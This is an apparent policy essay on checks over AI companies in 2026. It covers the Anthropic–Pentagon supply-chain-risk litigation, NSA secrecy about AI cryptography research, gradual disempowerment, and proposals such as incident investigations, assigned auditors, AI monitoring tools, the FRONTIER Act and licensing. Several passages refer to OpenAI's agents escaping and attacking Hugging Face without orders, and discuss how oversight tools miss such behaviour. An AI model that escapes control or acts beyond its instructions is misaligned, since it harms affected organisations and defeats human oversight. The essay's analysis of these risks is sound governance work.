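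That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that Congress had written surveillance law before AI changed what was possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within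 hours. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

#### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic. A month later, the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

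| | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on contractors, and the designation under a 2010 provision | The designation under a 2018 law |
| Whose sabotage the law covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
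| Whether Claude was a special risk | No; it was no riskier than any other opaque AI model | Yes; its built-in restrictions had stopped some government tasks |
| Whether the process was fair | No; Anthropic had no hearing beforehand | Yes; Anthropic got prompt notice and a chance to respond |

Much of Lin's evidence came from the government. Emil Michael, an official, wrote in a Pentagon memo that the risk from Anthropic had grown partly because the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here". In April the White House was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Lin thought none of this was consistent with a real fear of sabotage.

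Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, drew the opposite conclusion from the timing. In the passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he accepts that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company. But he notes that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the Pentagon had kept offering it work until negotiations failed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the speech question.

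The judges also disagreed about what to conclude from Claude's opacity. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports. Lin answered that the same is true of every supplier's model. According to unrebutted evidence in her case, Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it, and the Pentagon tested each new model before using it.

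Katsas's account of the motive plausibly explains why the Pentagon decided to stop buying Claude. It explains much less well why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department. Lin found that the law gave Hegseth no power to impose that wider ban.

#### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government's supporters say that a contractor should not control military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vital supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful uses. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time to request an exception to its limits. A commander under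 attack would hardly have time for that call. There is also a democratic argument for government control, because voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, which Anthropic and Lin both accepted it could do, but weaker reasons for calling the company a saboteur. Hegseth also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which makes sense only if the model was valuable and safe enough to use.

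Anthropic says the D.C. Circuit's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The technology trade association CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what might count as a supply chain risk. Frazier objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

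Anthropic also had unusual resources for resisting. Fifteen outside briefs supported it in Washington, from groups including retired military officers, former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Thayer filed the only brief for the government. Anthropic went to court even though it feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. A small company facing the same ultimatum would probably have signed.

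Contract terms are a fragile protection. A supplier can drop them, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, or lose the contract to a rival with fewer objections. Congress could set limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons that would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court agrees to rehear the case, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain even though Anthropic won in California.

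### Secrecy for security

Governments sometimes have good reasons to restrict what outsiders can see, which makes abuse of that power hard to spot. In early December 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and to confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, did not announce a pause. It said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

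Secrecy deprives the public of the kind of scrutiny that Anthropic's published results received. On 30 November the company released four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist quantum computers. One described a new attack. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, a panel of cryptographers concluded that the attack did not break the American standards, and the US standards agency said on 3 December that it remained confident in them. Only a small circle can assess the unpublished weaknesses, so the public has to take the companies' word that there is no immediate threat.

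The NSA's history supports arguments for both secrecy and openness. In the 1970s, the agency helped protect a national encryption standard against a form of attack that academics did not publish until around 1990. But it also kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years. Somebody stole its tool for exploiting the flaw, and attackers used the tool in WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals in 2017.

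Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because no one can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Withholding the details of a flaw until engineers can fix it seems clearly right. Letting the NSA supervise all further research is riskier, because part of its job is to break other countries' codes, and it may sometimes prefer that a flaw stay unfixed.

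### A check that depends on people

Powerful organisations have always needed large numbers of people to carry out their orders, and some of those people have refused. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and Google did not renew the contract.

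*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove people's check on governments and companies without a coup or a rogue machine. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI does more of the work, they can more easily ignore people. Companies will find it hard to hold back, because one that keeps people in jobs AI can do for less will lose business to one that doesn't. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies also has less reason to listen to voters, and the companies can use their growing wealth to shape the law. States that live on oil revenue are a rough precedent, because they depend less on taxing their citizens.

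A calculation with invented numbers shows how much could change. Suppose an illegal operation needs 500 people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing and exposing it, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody does is

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

If AI does most of the work and only 20 people have to take part, the chance rises to

0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%

The first figure is too optimistic about people. They often follow their colleagues, and brutal governments have rarely lacked willing staff. AI workers might also refuse. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude compares the model to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it not to help anyone seize power illegitimately, including Anthropic. But 500 copies of one model would probably all make the same choice, so they might protect people little better than a single copy would. In the Pentagon case, the D.C. Circuit treated Claude's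 built-in restrictions as part of the security risk. A government that can exclude a supplier for such restrictions can staff itself with models that obey.

One objection to Kulveit and colleagues is that people can keep power without being economically useful. Pensioners mostly don't work, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions, and laws, votes and property could protect everyone in the same way. But pensioners depend on officials, judges and police who have parents and will retire themselves, which would not be true of AI systems in those jobs. Another objection is that AI could strengthen ordinary people, for example by giving a small non-profit the legal help it needs to fight a subpoena, though wealthy organisations can buy more of the same help. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will spread slowly, people should also have time to notice the change and vote against it,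 although armies and AI companies may adopt AI faster.

### Are AI systems a fourth actor?

Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions will stop needing people. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) instead claim in *The Digital Gorilla* that some advanced AI systems already hold power of their own. They add AI as a fourth actor beside people, the state and enterprises, and trace five kinds of power among the four: economic, epistemic (over what people know), narrative, authoritative and physical. They do not treat the press and non-profits as separate actors.

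They object that lawmakers treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure, and that each comparison produces a different, partial set of rules. The EU's AI Act, for example, sorts many systems by how people will use them, which they think directs attention to uses after developers have already made the important design choices. They propose dividing authority among several levels and centres, with all four actors checking one another. They limit the proposal to liberal democracies with market economies, and say it implies nothing about whether AI systems are conscious or deserve legal personhood.

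The attack on Hugging Face gives the idea some support, since the agents attacked without orders and it is awkward to call them a tool that OpenAI was using. Even so, California sued OpenAI, which has money to lose and managers who can testify. An AI system has neither, so it cannot easily be held accountable in Bovens's sense.

Calling the system an actor could also let its developer shift blame onto it. More than 150 experts raised this objection in 2018, after the European Parliament suggested a legal status of "electronic persons" for advanced robots. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues avoid the legal problem by rejecting personhood, but a company could still call its system an actor when defending itself in public.

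AI systems also probably do not form one group in the way that a state does. A program that screens loan applications exercises the bank's power, and a rival bank's program may work against it. In such cases, holding the bank responsible is simpler and better for accountability. The fourth category is more useful for agents that act against their instructions or coordinate across several companies' systems, where asking only what the owner intended would miss the danger.

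## What could make the checks faster or stronger?

Reformers have proposed remedies for four weaknesses in the checks on AI companies. Outsiders often cannot see the evidence, overseers depend on the companies they oversee, officials act slowly, and a company may lose little by breaking a rule.

| Proposal | Weakness it addresses | Main cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory investigation of serious incidents | Access | A permanent expert body; less commercial secrecy | Aviation's safety record |
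| Legal protection for outside researchers | Access | Some attackers will pose as researchers | Similar protection in computer security |
| Government-assigned auditors, paid from a common fund | Independence | A levy on developers | The Gujarat trial |
| Duties that start automatically | Speed | Some rules will start in a poor form | American hazardous waste law |
| AI tools for overseers | Speed | False alarms and missed cases | Mixed results in the Hugging Face case |
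| Liability, and suits by citizens and states | Enforcement | Legal fees and weak claims | Changes to chatbots after lawsuits |

### Investigating AI incidents like air crashes

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes but does not regulate airlines or aircraft makers, so it can criticise the regulator as freely as the manufacturer. It can compel companies to provide records and testimony, and it publishes its findings. Courts cannot use its conclusions as evidence in a suit for damages, which gives companies less reason to obstruct its investigations. The board costs about $140 million a year, 14 times the budget of the federal centre that tests AI. Flying has become much safer since the board began work in 1967, though better aircraft and training also contributed.

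With similar powers, the people who investigated the attack on Hugging Face could have examined OpenAI's safeguards, which their agreement with the company excluded. In its own proposal to the companies, METR calls for them to log incidents systematically and for independent researchers to lead or review inquiries into the worst ones, The Decoder reports. Investigators would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fix would deal with the cause. They could even remove part of the training data and retrain the model to see whether the behaviour disappeared, though this would be expensive. Unlike air-crash investigators, they could also put the same model back in a similar situation hundreds of times.

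Because a full inquiry might take months, METR suggests narrower early ones to establish the basic facts. Aviation already does this. Indonesia's investigators published a preliminary report on the Lion Air crash within about a month, describing how the 737 MAX had repeatedly pushed its own nose down. The FAA still let the planes keep flying, so fast investigation is not enough without a regulator willing to act on the findings.

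Investigators also need to hear about near misses. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots since 1976, and the FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that a pilot reports within ten days. A similar promise would reassure AI developers who fear that reporting problems will only help prosecutors. It should cover only prompt reports of honest mistakes, or a reckless company could escape punishment by confessing.

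A company's terms of use may forbid the tests that outside researchers want to run. In August 2021 Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements on its site. In 2024 more than 100 AI researchers signed an open letter asking developers not to ban or sue people who test models in good faith. Security researchers already have some protection, because the US Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to bring hacking charges over good-faith research. A law could extend this protection to civil suits and account bans, on condition that researchers tell the developer about a dangerous flaw before they publish it. This would cost little, but it would help only with models that outsiders can already use.

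### Auditors that companies neither choose nor pay

In the Gujarat trial, false pollution readings became much rarer once factories no longer chose and paid their own auditors. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes a similar system for AI, in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and pay them from industry fees. The memo recommends private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent.

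The clearinghouse would be a federal body too, so a president could put pressure on the officials who assign auditors. Drawing accredited auditors by lot, as the Gujarat researchers did, would leave those officials little influence over the choice. A more serious weakness is that the fees would be optional, so a developer with something to hide could stay out. A compulsory levy would fix that cheaply. If the levy were 0.1% of revenue, a developer earning $20 billion a year would pay $20 million, twice the federal testing centre's whole budget.

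### Duties that start automatically

An agency can stall a law by never writing the detailed rules. Kornbluh suggests default rules that take effect whenever the agency misses its deadline. Congress did this for hazardous waste in 1984, when it gave the Environmental Protection Agency a series of dates for setting treatment standards. If the agency missed one, the law would ban companies from disposing of those wastes on land. Companies therefore had reason to want the agency to finish, and it issued the last group of standards in May 1990, the month they were due. This is only one example, but the method worked on an agency that was used to missing deadlines.

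The default outcome when a reviewer does not act matters a great deal. Thalidomide would have gone on sale in the United States by default if Frances Kelsey had stopped objecting. If an AI law instead kept a model off the market until a reviewer approved it, a slow reviewer could hold up a useful and harmless model indefinitely. A sensible compromise would require approval before release only for models that reach a dangerous level of ability.

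Someone then has to measure that ability, which Anthropic found hard to do for biology. The law could require precautions unless the developer showed that its model lacked the ability. This rule would apply to some harmless models. It would also give developers a reason to prefer easy tests, so it would work much better if they could not choose who tested their models.

### AI tools for overseers

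AI can read records far faster than a small public agency or non-profit. It helped Hugging Face catch OpenAI's agents, but the model METR's investigators used missed some of the evidence.

Even an accurate tool can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose an overseer has a million records of agents' work, 100 of which show dangerous behaviour. A tool that catches 90% of the dangerous records and wrongly flags 1% of the others would produce 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Checking every alarm would take people about 840 hours at five minutes each. If the tool still caught 90% but wrongly flagged only 0.01%, there would be about 190 alarms, and nearly half would be real. In both cases, the tool would miss ten dangerous records.

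Faults that the tool shares with the agents are harder to deal with, because checking its alarms doesn't reveal the violations it missed. Overseers can reduce this risk by using models from more than one developer, reading a random sample of unflagged records themselves, and planting known violations to see how many the tool finds. These measures cost far less than employing enough people to read every record.

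### Lawsuits as a second chance at enforcement

The state AI laws depend on an attorney general who is willing to sue. Kornbluh proposes letting citizens sue to enforce the rules, as environmental laws do, and letting state attorneys general enforce federal ones. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, citizens must give the government 60 days' notice before they sue a polluter, and they cannot sue if it is already prosecuting the case diligently. Citizens can therefore act when the government does not, without duplicating its case. However, American courts generally require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury, which is difficult if a violation only put people in danger.

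Other proposals would help people harmed by AI. A House Democrat released a draft in October 2026 that would make it easier to sue AI developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Kornbluh also suggests that a court could treat a breach of the safety rules as evidence of negligence. Victims would then have less need to pay experts to show what a careful developer would have done.

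### What the plans of late 2026 would do

Politicians have combined these remedies into three larger plans. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined the SAFE AI Act on 19 November 2026, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly's plan is *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026). California's Government Operations Agency wrote the third for Governor Gavin Newsom, with advice from four experts. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises it.

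| | SAFE AI Act | Kelly's framework | Report for Newsom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would check models | Testers whom the government assigns | Federal examiners based inside companies | Auditors with a state licence |
| When | Before release or broad internal use | While the company builds the model | During training, development and deployment |
| Emergency power to stop a model | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes |
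| Stage in early December 2026 | Outline; the sponsors are still writing the bill | Framework, with no statutory text | Recommendations |

All three would reach models before release, which is the largest gap in the existing laws and the stage at which OpenAI's agents escaped.

Kelly's plan borrows from the rules for nuclear sites and dangerous germs. Federal standards, security and health agencies would have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels and the safeguards required at each level. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Examiners would have full access to facilities and models, but no say over business decisions or content moderation. Kornbluh credits Kelly with making companies liable when they knowingly hide serious risks, but that clause is in the plan's section on military and intelligence AI, so it may not cover ordinary products.

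Examiners who work inside a company see problems early, but they may come to think like its staff, as happened with the FAA and Boeing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at every nuclear power plant, limits how long each inspector can stay at one site. Kelly's framework has no such limit and should add one.

The report for Newsom recommends that California set baseline standards itself instead of letting companies write their own, and that the state be able to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Newsom ordered this work in September, and the order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). His term ends in January 2027, so the legislature and his successor will decide whether to adopt the recommendations. California has already enacted SB 813, on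 organisations that verify the safety of AI, and AB 1405, on a public register of AI auditors.

#### The FRONTIER Act

One federal proposal has reached Congress as a bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that it was referred to two House committees. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

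The FRONTIER Act would make developers report a loss of control even if no one was hurt, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). The attack on Hugging Face would probably count as a loss of control. The bill's heavier duties would apply to companies with $50 million in revenue that had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* explains. This improves on the state laws' $500 million revenue test, because a company can build a dangerous model before it sells much.

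Officials would have 180 days to write each of three main sets of rules. In that time, the length of tasks that AI models can handle would roughly double on the slowest of METR's estimated trends and quadruple on the fastest. Rules about conduct, such as a duty to report break-ins, would go out of date more slowly than rules tied to a particular test score.

#### The power to order a shutdown

FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains that the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development or deployment if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This could remove months of delay, but only if the secretary knew about the danger. During the attack on Hugging Face, even OpenAI did not know about it. Emergency powers are therefore much more useful alongside examiners or rapid reporting.

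A government could also abuse emergency shutdown powers. The Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to drop its limits on military use, and an official with such powers could make a similar threat. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes prompt judicial review of emergency orders. The law would need to define "prompt" in days, since the two courts that heard Anthropic's cases took more than five months to reach their judgments.

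### Who should be in charge?

These remedies could fit into several quite different systems.

| Design | Who would have the final say | What it would keep of the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed private regulators | Government over the regulators, and they over developers | All four, but private firms would do much of the state's checking |
| Co-governance | Officials and members of the public together | All four, with a formal role for residents and users |
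| Single licensing agency | The agency | All four, with the other three mainly informing the agency |
| Lighter rules | Customers and courts | Companies, the press, non-profits and courts, with little for regulators to do |
| Negotiated slowdown | Governments, or companies by agreement | All four, with more time to act |

#### Licensed private regulators

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in 2019. A government would decide what outcomes it wanted and license private firms to achieve them. Every developer would have to hire one, and the firms would compete to find better and cheaper methods. Hadfield was one of the four advisers on the report for Newsom. The FRONTIER Act would license private verifiers to assess the largest developers.

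Supporters of a licensed testing industry think it could create expertise that nobody has yet. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that the government cannot simply pay for the right tests because they do not exist, and that a licensed industry would attract the money and talent to invent them.

Regulators could compete by being lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before 2008 when they gave good grades to bad securities whose sellers paid their fees. Hadfield and Clark answer that a lenient regulator would miss the government's targets and lose its licence. That works for common harms but poorly for rare ones. If a careless regulator's clients had a 5% chance of a disaster each year, the regulator would still have a 77% chance of a clean record after five years (0.95⁵). Assigning regulators to developers, instead of letting developers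 choose, would remove much of the temptation to be lenient.

ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that government should do this work at first and hand it over gradually, because no independent private market for it exists. This order seems safer, provided the government's testers get a much bigger budget.

#### Co-governance

*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* argues that AI will affect everyone, so everyone should have a part in governing it. It calls for rules that are more flexible and closer to the people they affect than a single national system would be. As evidence that people want this, it cites a survey in which seven in ten Americans said ordinary people had too little influence over Congress. It also interprets support for open-source models, which anyone can study and modify, as a wish to spread power over AI more widely.

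Public participation may change nothing, however. One of the chapter's footnotes describes a hearing at 11 p.m. in a nearly empty council chamber in Texas. A speaker asked whether there would be a chance to weigh in, and the mayor said she was already doing so. "With any power?" the speaker replied. Members of the public also know less than developers about what a model can do.

It would be best to give a citizens' panel authority over questions that do not need an engineer, such as whether the local police should use facial recognition. Laypeople can also handle more technical matters if they have time. The board that reviewed genetic engineering for Cambridge, Massachusetts, consisted of residents who did not work in the field, and it took about half a year. That is too slow for an emergency, so co-governance would have to work alongside faster checks.

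#### A single licensing agency

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that comes close to this design. It would create a compulsory programme in the Department of Energy to test the most powerful models before they go on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing. Kornbluh favours an expert agency like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with its own source of funding.

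Such an agency might become too cautious, because officials get the blame for accidents but seldom for useful products that never appear. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved the construction of new reactors for the first time since 1978, though high costs and weak demand explain much of that gap. The power to refuse can also be valuable, as it was when the FDA kept thalidomide off the US market.

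The worse problem is that a single licensing agency, if mistaken, captured or politically controlled, could approve a dangerous model or block a critic's model. Defenders of licensing can answer that it need not replace the other checks. States could keep their own laws, citizens could sue the agency for ignoring its duties, and outside researchers could test the models it had approved. A licensing agency would fit well within distributed oversight if those checks were in place, but without them the country would depend heavily on whoever appointed the agency's head.

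#### Lighter rules

Supporters of lighter rules want to rely mostly on competition and liability. Senator Ted Cruz offered a "light-touch" plan in September 2025, with a regulatory "sandbox" meant to encourage innovation, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law should override state laws because a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing.

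For frontier models, that patchwork is still fairly uniform because the three state laws are similar. Overriding the states could also remove a useful backup. In September, ARI (2026) and other non-profits urged the Senate to set a minimum standard and let states go further, and the SAFE AI Act takes the same approach. A single national standard makes more sense if it is strict and somebody enforces it.

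Liability has a larger gap, because a company cannot lose more than it has. If releasing a model carries a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $10 billion. But a company worth $200 billion has an expected loss of only $2 billion, so it would gain by releasing the model for any profit above that. The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have become disasters. That would narrow the gap, but only if there were enough smaller accidents for courts to learn from before a large one.

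#### A negotiated slowdown

Governments could also slow AI development so that the checks have less progress to keep up with. If AI improved at half its current pace, it would advance only as much during a 23-month response as it now does in 11.5 months. Kornbluh reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders propose banning recursive self-improvement, while the report for Newsom proposes letting California cap it. Slowing development would also delay whatever good more advanced models might do, including in medical research.

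Voluntary appeals have a poor record. An open letter in March 2023 asked every developer to pause training its most powerful models for six months, and no leading company did. One objection to a binding agreement is that rivals, especially in other countries, could carry on in secret. Supporters reply that training a frontier model takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. Arms control offers a precedent, since American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites under a treaty signed in 1987.

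But missiles are easier to count than research ideas. Better training methods let developers do more with the same chips, and a company could work on them without building anything visible from outside. So inspectors would need to see what AI agents were doing inside each company, which no government can yet do reliably even at home. A slowdown among American companies alone would be easier to verify, but it would need a law or an exemption from competition rules, because rivals who agree to delay their products risk an antitrust case.
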